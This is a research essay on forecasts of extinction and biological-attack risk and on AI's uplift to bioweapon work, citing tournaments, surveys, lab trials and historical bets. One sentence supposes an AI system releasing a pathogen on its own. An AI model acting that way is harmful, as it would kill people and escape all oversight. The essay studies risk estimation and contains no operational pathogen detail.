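The first row differs from the earlier figures because it covers only people who also answered the later survey. The gap between the groups narrows from about ninefold to sixfold when both assume AGI, so most of their disagreement is about what AGI would do.

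These answers also fit together poorly. If superforecasters thought advanced AI was more likely than not by 2060, and gave extinction a 1% chance once AGI had arrived, their overall figure should be at least 0.5%, more than double the 0.225% they gave. The two definitions of advanced AI differ, and multiplying medians is unreliable, so it may be that no individual forecaster was inconsistent. Still, the gap suggests that the superforecasters' published figure for AI could have been about twice as high if the organisers had asked for it in two steps, which is how Ord reached his own estimate.

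Superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, so more than 90% of the risk they estimated falls after 2050. The AI experts gave 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%, which puts a little under two-thirds of their estimated risk after 2050.

### Few large attacks but a high total

The biorisk experts' answers contain a stranger mismatch. Here are the median numbers of events that each group expected by 2050:

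| Events by 2050 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological attacks with over 1,000 deaths, by states | 1 | 1.4 |
| Biological attacks with over 1,000 deaths, by others | 1 | 2 |
| Biological attacks with over 100,000 deaths, by states | 0.15 | 0 |
| Biological attacks with over 100,000 deaths, by others | 0.038 | 0 |
| Laboratory escapes with over 1,000 deaths | 0.68 | 0.5 |

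The experts expected more attacks with a thousand deaths than superforecasters did, but fewer attacks with 100,000 deaths, fewer laboratory escapes, and fewer international public-health emergencies. Yet their probability that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, by 2100 was 2.6 times the superforecasters', even though any attack that deadly would also count as one with 100,000 deaths.

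Williams suggests two explanations. Forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes. Or the experts may have been thinking of routes the questions left out, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen on its own, which might not count as an attack by a state or a non-state group.

The different end dates explain part of the discrepancy. If the experts' 10.25% were spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, about 4% would fall before 2050, and anyone who expected technology to make attacks easier would put even less in that earlier period. The question asked for a number of events, so someone who expects 0.04 may well answer zero, which is by far the most likely number. A large minority may also have given higher answers, which the median of zero would not show.

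These points make the mismatch less serious, but they don't remove it. Superforecasters answered the same question with fractions, which are consistent with their much lower totals. The experts' zeros probably mean that some of them based their answers about attacks on the historical record, which contains no confirmed attack with 100,000 deaths, and their answers about 2100 on a general expectation that technology will become more dangerous. If so, their high total depends mostly on the second half of the century and on routes for which the tournament collected no forecasts.

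The median expert predicted that 10.5 countries would be widely thought to have active weapons programmes by 2050, compared with 7 for superforecasters, which suggests that the experts were not relaxed about such programmes.

### Four months of argument

The organisers hoped that the two sides would persuade each other, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other. The largest shift they mention was on extinction from AI by 2100, where the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38% and the AI experts' from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger and colleagues put little weight on even this change, because news during the tournament or the loss of half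 the experts could have contributed to it.

Karger read many of the exchanges as they happened and found their quality very uneven. In one, an expert cited Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and they made no progress after that. In others, one person pointed out a fact the other had forgotten, and the other changed their forecast.

The 2025 paper suggests that people searched for evidence that confirmed their existing views, especially on questions where they could never be proved wrong. Its evidence is that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. That pattern could also arise without bias, since someone who expects the danger to arrive after 2050 has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's review of the questions resolved so far found no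 correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

Forecasters may have been reluctant to change their forecasts after committing to them publicly. The 2025 paper, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, says that forecasters were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and that this choice "may have been a mistake". Delphi studies avoid this problem by keeping participants anonymous.

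More time and better discussion don't seem to be enough to produce agreement, at least about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject, and Karger thinks they came to understand one another's arguments, but they hardly converged. The answer to the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

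The two groups agreed more about the distant future. For a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including the death of half of humanity, the worried group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous. The XPT disagreement over pathogens could also be partly about timing, but the follow-up covered only AI.

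### Worry across risks and skill at predicting others

Participants who gave high probabilities for one risk tended to give high probabilities for the others. Karger suspects that some see the world as fragile and others as resilient, but says the data can't show whether the pattern reflects temperament or a real connection between the risks. AI could connect them, since someone who expects it to make biological attacks and nuclear war easier should rate all three risks higher.

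But general pessimism can't fully explain the experts' higher estimates. Superforecasters and experts both put the probability of extinction from causes such as asteroids, which have a long physical record, at about 0.004%. They also nearly agreed on the probability of a catastrophe from natural pathogens. Experts were much more worried than superforecasters mainly about risks that are hard to estimate from past records.

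Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower figures. The best fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, which was also below the figure for all superforecasters.

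There are good reasons not to treat this as evidence that the lower numbers are right. The best fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also reports that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years, so they may just know one another's views.

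The scores may also favour low forecasts because of how errors are measured. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and the 2025 paper found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. If errors are measured in percentage points and the group's median is 3%, someone who believes the risk is 0.001% and assumes the group agrees is off by only about 3 points, while someone who believes it is 50% and assumes the same is off by 47. These errors are weak evidence about who is right about AI.

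### How the question changes the number

The organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public online. The respondents' median estimates were 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. The organisers then showed the same people eight to ten known probabilities of rare events and asked again. The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause.

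The AI estimate fell by a factor of about 600,000, far more than any disagreement between superforecasters and experts. Part of the fall was probably due to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. When the organisers removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest one left, perhaps to mean "very unlikely" without having a particular number in mind.

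The effect would probably be smaller for superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities, and for the experts, many of whom had considered these risks before. Karger said in 2024 that nobody had yet run the test on either group. Until someone does, the difference between 0.01% and 1% for an engineered pathogen could partly reflect how people write small numbers.

The public's relative estimates changed less. AI accounted for 40% of their total risk estimate at first and 50% afterwards, even though both the AI estimate and the total had fallen sharply. This supports comparing risks within one set of answers, but the interview doesn't give the public's figures for engineered pathogens, so we can't tell whether the AI-to-pathogen ratio would be equally stable.

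### Published reviews

The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of research outside the usual journal system, released two evaluations of the tournament's 2023 report: *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) in July and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) in August. *Deep Analysis* lists the main criticisms from the summary of both. The reviewers said that the confidence intervals didn't capture the uncertainty properly, that the organisers hadn't estimated how far forecasts depended on one another or carried out statistical inference, and that their way of combining forecasts was unsuitable. They also criticised the lack of training for participants.

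The complaint about confidence intervals matters most for anyone quoting the medians. The organisers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, drawing many new samples from the existing answers and seeing how much the median moved. An interval calculated this way shows how far the median might shift with a different sample of similar people, but not how unsure each forecaster was or how far the whole group might be from the truth. The problem is worse because the forecasters had argued in teams for months, so their answers were not independent.

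The summary also includes questions about whether the choice of experts was reasonable, whether showing people earlier forecasts had anchored them, and whether the organisers had done enough about dropouts. The public survey gives good reason to worry about anchoring. For the pathogen figures, the choice of experts and the dropouts are at least as serious, because so few biorisk experts remained.

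According to *Deep Analysis*, the 2025 journal version kept the 2023 report's medians and bootstrapped intervals, added a discussion of Delphi methods and a formal arrangement for sharing data, and contained less about dropouts. It also removed the report's section on the need for better ways of asking about very small probabilities.

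## Expert forecasts of a human-caused epidemic with and without AI help

In the XPT, the biorisk experts' median forecast for extinction came from seven people. For its 2025 study of AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about a much smaller and nearer event, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. A catastrophe would kill about 8,000 times as many, so the answers are not probabilities of extinction.

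Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, they included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried than the average biologist, but a sample of 46 is still much better than a sample of seven.

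Participants first gave a probability with no special assumptions. They then gave one for each of 13 scenarios in which AI had achieved a particular result in the first quarter of 2026, and further ones for scenarios with safeguards. These are some of the experts' medians:

| Assumption | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
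| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with model safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The generalists' answers were similar to the experts'. This may be because the question asked only about 100,000 deaths, whereas the XPT's hundredfold gap came mostly from disagreement about how likely a catastrophe was to lead to extinction.

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline, and the safeguards remove 0.85 of those points, or about 90%. The experts assumed both that developers would have to keep the most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse), and that major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. In the United States, that screening was still voluntary in spring 2026 (Teran, 2026,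 *AIxBio Horizon Scan*), although two senators had introduced a bill in February to make it compulsory. The 0.4% forecast therefore assumes stronger safeguards than exist now.

### A result expected after 2030

A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives to one event on the supposition that another has happened. The 1.5% is a forecast of this kind. The experts weren't predicting a 1.5% risk in 2028, only saying what they would expect if AI had reached that score by early 2026. The baseline has to average over both possibilities. If *c* is the chance that AI reaches the score in time, and *r* is the risk if it doesn't, then

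0.3% = *c* × 1.5% + (1 − *c*) × *r*

Since *r* can't be negative, an expert who gave exactly these two answers must have thought *c* was at most 20%. The real answers are group medians, so the equation need not hold exactly, but that limit fits the median respondent's view that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030.

OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The test, called the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of difficult questions about why an experiment has gone wrong, many of which include a picture. According to a 2026 interview by 80,000 Hours, virologists who answered only questions in their own specialities got about 22% right, the best human teams about 40%, and the best AI model about 45%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that o3 outscored 94% of the experts.

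Forecasters who said the risk would be 1.5% a year if AI passed the test should now believe that figure if the pass is all they have learned, but they have also learned which AI passed and how soon. People who expected the result in the 2030s may have been picturing an AI system with many other abilities that o3 lacked, in which case the pass was weaker evidence of danger than they had assumed and their estimate should be lower. But AI had also improved much faster than they expected, so the models of 2028 may be more capable than the ones they had in mind when they gave their baseline, which would be a reason to raise it. The study can't settle which consideration is stronger because the institute asked its questions before the news.

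These forecasts are conditional, so the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% doesn't measure how much harm a chatbot that passes the test would cause. An expert may think an epidemic is more likely in a world where AI passes the test partly because such a world has faster technological progress in general, including in biological design tools and laboratory automation.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI, estimates the annual probability of an epidemic, counting only those started by a lone attacker or a very small group. Righetti estimated how many people have the skills, how many of those would try, how many would get past the authorities, and how often an attack would cause an epidemic. This gave 0.15% a year without AI help, and 1.0% if AI enabled an extra tenth of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex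 as influenza and also helped with planning the attack. Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five superforecasters) gave median estimates of 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it.

In all three sets of figures, therefore, the risk is five to seven times as high with AI. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Righetti used data from a forecasting survey and the institute helped run the review. The ranges are also wide. Righetti's 90% interval runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it, so most of the first interval lies within the second.

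### The Active Site trial

Both the experts and Righetti had to guess how much AI would help an untrained person in a real laboratory. In summer 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit, tested this in an experiment described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus.

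Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference is too small to show whether AI helped or hindered, since two more finishers in the AI group would have reversed it.

So the trial left open whether AI helps. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. In a post hoc analysis that pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and some reduction in success, but makes a very large benefit unlikely. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks before they stopped.

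The trial provides only limited evidence about real attacks. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and participants tackled separate tasks instead of one complete project. Both choices made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. But participants had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker could spend years, and they had no particular reason to want to succeed beyond their pay.

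The result is surprising given how well AI does on computer-based biology problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on such problems as novices without it, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Participants in the laboratory may also have gotten less from the models than they could have, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

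### Forecasts before and after the trial

As the trial was ending, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to find out what people expected from it. The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give their median predictions for the share of people who would finish the core tasks:

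| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The gap between the groups could also be due to chance, since there were only 17 virologists, and Parry and colleagues' tests don't rule that out.

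The same people's median estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. This is the best available evidence on whether the risk "became" 1.5% when o3 passed the virology test. The institute surveyed this new panel after o3's result, and its estimate matched the earlier experts' baseline, even though the definition of an outbreak was now slightly broader, covering any that killed 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The two panels contained different people, and some in the second may not have heard about the test, but there is no sign that specialists and forecasters in general had moved to 1.5%.

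The forecasts varied widely around the median. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

Three months later the institute told the forecasters how the trial had turned out, and 65 of them answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best. These changes are small given how wrong most people had been about the trial. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then, which may explain some of the change.

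A modest reaction is reasonable, because the question covered laboratory accidents and state programmes as well as attacks by individuals. An AI system that doesn't help beginners wouldn't make any of these less likely.

The forecasters reacted more strongly to a hypothetical result. They gave a median outbreak risk of 0.7% when asked to suppose that a 2026 repeat of the trial found 25% of the AI group succeeding, against 5% of the other group. Yet before the real results came out, they had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and had put the risk at only 0.3%. One explanation is that a jump from 5% to 25% in a single year would suggest much more capable systems by 2028. Another is unpacking bias, which may also have affected the Oxford survey.

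### Moulange's 1–2%

The highest recent annual figure comes from Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. In the 80,000 Hours interview on 16 January 2026, he put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic at "something like 1% to 2% this year". He told listeners not to take his word for it, and said that experts the Forecasting Research Institute convened in 2025 "came out with a number around 1% to 2%". Wiblin, the interviewer, calls Moulange's estimate "consistent with" that work in a written summary.

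Of the 2025 study's published medians, only the conditional ones, such as the 1.5%, fall in this range. The experts' forecast without any assumption was 0.3%. Their question was also about 2028 instead of 2026, and it covered any human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, including a laboratory accident in which AI played no part. An AI-enabled pandemic is a narrower event, so it should have a lower probability.

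Moulange could defend the comparison by arguing that the conditional figure now applies because AI has already passed the virology test. That argument is legitimate, but it is his own inference, not the experts'. The later panel's estimates of 0.3% and then 0.2% are evidence against it. His 1–2% is best treated as one well-informed person's opinion, five to ten times higher than the most recent group median.

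His reasons for worry don't depend on that number. Moulange thinks companies and researchers have focused too much on novices, partly because undergraduates are cheap and easy to recruit. Beginners may fail however much advice they get, and the most capable state programmes hardly need any, so AI should make the most difference to people in between, such as those with a doctorate in a relevant field. He points to Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists, who gained little from a model released in early 2025 but came close to the company's threshold for concern with one released in late 2025. Those trials were small and tested written plans. If Moulange is right, though, the Active Site result is reassuring only about novices, who are the least important group to worry about.

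### Evidence from later in 2026

By late 2026, the models in the Active Site trial were several generations old. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including on parts of the work that require no manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they answer badly worded questions better. Some failures that seemed to come from a lack of practical experience were therefore caused by the AI, and a new trial could find a larger benefit. The analysis came from the research organisation RAND and from SecureBio, which created the virology test and so has some stake in showing that good scores matter. The analysis also can't show how many participants would have succeeded with better advice.

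The forecasters had expected slow improvement. After hearing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of people with AI would finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues' findings make those predictions look low, but in November 2026 they still described trials with newer models as future work. No comparable panel appears to have published a new estimate of the outbreak risk since the 0.2% estimate.

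There are only a few scattered, smaller studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials with human participants since 2023. Two of these were laboratory trials with only eight and ten people, and neither found a clear effect. In a trial of written work, people did 2.5 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.7 times as well with the smaller Sonnet 4. Written trials usually find more benefit than laboratory trials, so the scarcity of large laboratory trials matters.

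In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the AI developer Reflection tested whether its new model gave novices more help with planning than an existing model, Kimi K3. Comparing two models can show whether releasing the new one adds to the danger, but not how much danger already exists. The study was too small to reach statistical significance, and nobody checked whether the plans would work. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

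Developers have meanwhile become more worried about users with some training. Teran reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both judged that their leading models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could meaningfully help people with some technical background but could not match expert help in developing a new catastrophic weapon. Anthropic described the remaining catastrophic biological risk, with its safeguards in place, as "very low but not negligible". That description could fit either 0.2% or 0.002%, so it is too vague to check the forecasters' numbers against.

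### From 100,000 deaths to a catastrophe

A risk of 0.3% a year and an XPT superforecaster's 0.01% by 2100 can both be right because they refer to events of very different severity. The 1918 influenza killed at least 170 times as many people as the threshold in the 2025 study, yet more than 90% of humanity survived. In Righetti's model, the central estimate for an epidemic that takes off is 2.5 million deaths. The top of the 90% range is 10 million, about an eightieth of the deaths required for a catastrophe.

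Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism model shows how far apart the two kinds of risk can be. With one attack a year and an exponent of 0.5, the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 100,000 people is

100,000⁻⁰·⁵ × 1 = 0.32%

which is almost exactly the experts' baseline. The match is a coincidence, since the experts were also counting accidents. But the same model puts the risk of extinction at only 0.014% over a whole century. Someone could therefore accept the experts' 0.3% in full and still think extinction from a pathogen very unlikely. Someone else could accept it and agree with Ord's 1 in 30, by assuming that a larger share of attackers would be trying, and able, to kill everyone.

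A fivefold increase in the risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people does not imply a fivefold increase in the risk of extinction. Most of the scenarios described here involve AI helping more people to make viruses that already exist. Ord expects little existential risk from these viruses, even if they are modified. If he is right, epidemics would become more frequent as more people became able to make influenza, but the worst case would not change much. The risk of extinction would rise more if AI helped experts or states to design something worse than anything in nature, which Moulange considers possible. He describes bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might not recognise, as an extinction-level concern. But most estimates he cites put these bacteria ten or more years away, and his 1–2% probability was for a viral pandemic.

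The panels weren't asked what share of the epidemics they forecast would kill a tenth of humanity, or everyone. They also gave no probability for AI killing people by other means, so their answers can't be used to calculate the ratio of AI risk to pathogen risk, whichever of the two includes AI-assisted epidemics.

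## How earlier forecasts about biology and AI turned out

No one can yet score a forecast for 2100, but some of the XPT's shorter-range questions now have answers, and the deadlines for several older forecasts of biological attacks have passed. If one group had clearly done better on these, that would be a reason to trust its long-range forecasts more.

### The tournament's first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. AI progress surprised both groups, and superforecasters most of all. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to what then happened:

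| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

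The experts gave each of these results between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters gave it, so each one favours the experts' view of AI by that factor. Multiplying the four factors gives about 65 to 1, but this counts the same evidence several times, because all four results largely reflect AI improving faster than people in 2022 expected. Together they are probably only slightly stronger evidence than one of them alone.

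Specialists may also just expect more progress in their own field than outsiders do. That made the experts' forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So the AI results don't show that specialists in general deserve more trust, and a biosecurity specialist's high estimate could prove more or less accurate than a superforecaster's.

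Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The participants' combined medians were only slightly better than the no-change rule and didn't beat the trend rule.

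The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Most of the bioweapons questions were probably of this kind. The institute's summary gives no separate results for them, and the surprises it describes are all in AI and climate technology.

The institute also sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Scores based on 38 questions are noisy, especially when several questions depend on the same trend, so the institute could have missed a modest link. For now, the forecasters' past accuracy doesn't help a reader choose between their long-range estimates.

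AI experts were less wrong than superforecasters about the pace of AI, which might be a reason to prefer their forecasts of AI risk. But expecting faster progress would close only part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Even when superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, they put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, below the 3% that AI experts gave for AI alone without that assumption.

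The XPT's misses on AI were probably not a fluke, because later forecasts also mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most, AI experts underestimated progress by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more bullish than most people, but he still predicted a top score of only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. Models reached 94% by September.

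### Forecasts of a biological attack

In late 2004 and early 2005, the US senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation, and 85 replied. In one question, he asked for the chance of a major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities", a term he didn't define further. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports a median of 10% and a mean of 19.7% for the next five years, and a median of 20% and a mean of 32.6% for the next ten. For the ten-year period, three respondents answered less than 4% and four answered 97% or more.

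No such attack happened in those ten years, or in the years that followed. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, conclude from this that the respondents were poor at prediction. That is too harsh on most of them, because someone who gives each of five events a 20% chance expects four of them not to happen.

Booker and colleagues' own calculations show how little a quiet period proves. These are some of the chances they give of seeing no attack, for different answers to the five-year question:

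| Stated chance of an attack in five years | No attack in 5 years | No attack in 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 95% | 81% |
| 15% | 85% | 52% |
| 25% | 75% | 32% |
| 55% | 45% | 4% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0006% |

The last column assumes that the risk stays constant for 20 years, which no respondent claimed. Even under that assumption, 20 quiet years would be strong evidence only against the high answers. For the median respondent, who said 10%, the chance of 20 quiet years would be about 66%.

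In one comparison, Booker and colleagues treat only answers of exactly zero as correct. This would make almost everyone wrong, even though a person who answers 10% hasn't predicted an attack. When they instead use the absence of attacks to update the survey's answers on nuclear terrorism and war, the average five-year estimate falls only from 16.4% to 12.8%. They offer this as an illustration, and the size of the adjustment seems about right. Having 80-odd respondents doesn't make the test stronger, because they all forecast the same event.

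Their criticism of the answers themselves is stronger. About 14% of respondents put the ten-year biological risk between 50% and 59%, while 9% put it in the 40s and 4% in the 60s. Many of the 14% had probably written 50%, which people often do when they have no idea. Such answers raise the mean, so the median better summarizes what the group believed.

Lugar warned that the survey wasn't a scientific poll, but few who cited it repeated the warning. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that referred to the survey by mid-2023, of which only 14 criticised its methods or results. Some of these critics pointed out that people who worry about threats to national security are more likely to become experts on them, and that a greater threat makes their expertise more valuable. Biorisk experts and AI safety researchers may be biased in the same ways, though these arguments don't show how large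 the bias is.

Lugar also put the combined risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack at up to 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues couldn't work out where these numbers came from. Compounding the four medians as if the risks were independent gives 48% and 67%, so Lugar's figures may have been calculated this way, although he wrote that this calculation would be invalid.

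In December 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress similarly forecast in its report *World at Risk* that terrorists were "more likely than not" to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted decisively and urgently. It also thought them more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. According to The Register (2008), the Houston Chronicle dropped the forecast's qualifications and told readers that the United States itself could expect an attack.

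The condition makes the forecast hard to score, because a defender can always argue that the world did act. At first, the commission evidently didn't think the world had. It quoted the forecast again in a progress report, *The Clock Is Ticking*. In January 2010 it restated the forecast to President Obama and called it unanimous (WMD Commission, 2010).

Henry Sokolski, one of the nine commissioners, had criticised the forecast. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, he said in an interview that it relied on a government estimate under which the attack might be a single letter bomb that killed one or several people. Bob Graham, who co-chaired the commission, pointed out that the 2001 anthrax letters killed only five people but cost billions of dollars. That is a fair reason to worry about small attacks, but most people who read about a weapon of mass destruction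 in the newspaper were surely picturing something much worse.

No attack on the scale Lugar had asked about occurred before the 2013 deadline. An incident that met only Sokolski's description could make the commission technically right without providing any evidence about the risk of a catastrophe.

### Rees's bet with Pinker

The astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote *Our Final Century*, bet on the website Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause at least a million casualties in one event. The casualties had to occur within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400, with the winnings going to charity.

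"Bioerror" meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other* quotes the bet's rules for counting casualties, which should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment and exclude indirect deaths. An event could therefore qualify with far fewer than a million deaths. *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*, from Hennessy's View, quotes an earlier, stricter bet from Rees's own book, in which he staked $1,000 on a million people being killed.

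Rees and Pinker explained their reasoning in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Pinker argued that a specific kind of extreme event that has never happened is unlikely to happen. He said that few people want senseless destruction, and only a fraction of those have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous pathogen. He also thought gloomy forecasts are encouraged because people treat pessimists as responsible and optimists as naive. Rees answered that a long run of small improvements can end in one sudden loss. He argued that regulators can't enforce rules everywhere because biotechnology uses small, widely available equipment, and that even one success is too many if the damage spreads worldwide.

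Someone who accepts a bet at even stakes and cares only about winning should think they have at least a 50% chance of winning. But Rees fervently hoped to lose. His bet may have been partly a warning, so it isn't a reliable guide to the probability he had in mind.

Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had passed to people from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. But neither man thought he could rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so they agreed to wait.

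Rees and Pinker agreed in 2022 on a rule for settling their bet. According to a December 2024 account by the writer Matt Ridley, who favours the laboratory explanation, Rees would win if two of eleven named public-health agencies had declared a laboratory leak more likely than not by the end of 2024. Pinker writes in *Betting men* (2024) that they took the rule from the forecasting site Metaculus because their original terms were too vague to decide the outcome.

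An agency that stayed silent would help Pinker as much as one that found evidence for an animal origin. Ridley checked the listed agencies, found that none had endorsed the leak explanation, and expected none to do so in time. Pinker also expected to win, but told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6. Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a leak, which would mean that his forecast had come true. Even so, the rule he and Pinker had agreed on would probably give the money to Pinker's side. Pinker acknowledged that winning the bet would not answer the scientific question.

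The origin of COVID-19 was still an open question in 2026. In July, *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) reported that the release of diaries by Anthony Fauci, a leading US health official during the pandemic, had revived the argument. In August, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* reported a new poll of superforecasters, who favoured a natural origin at about the same rate as two years earlier.

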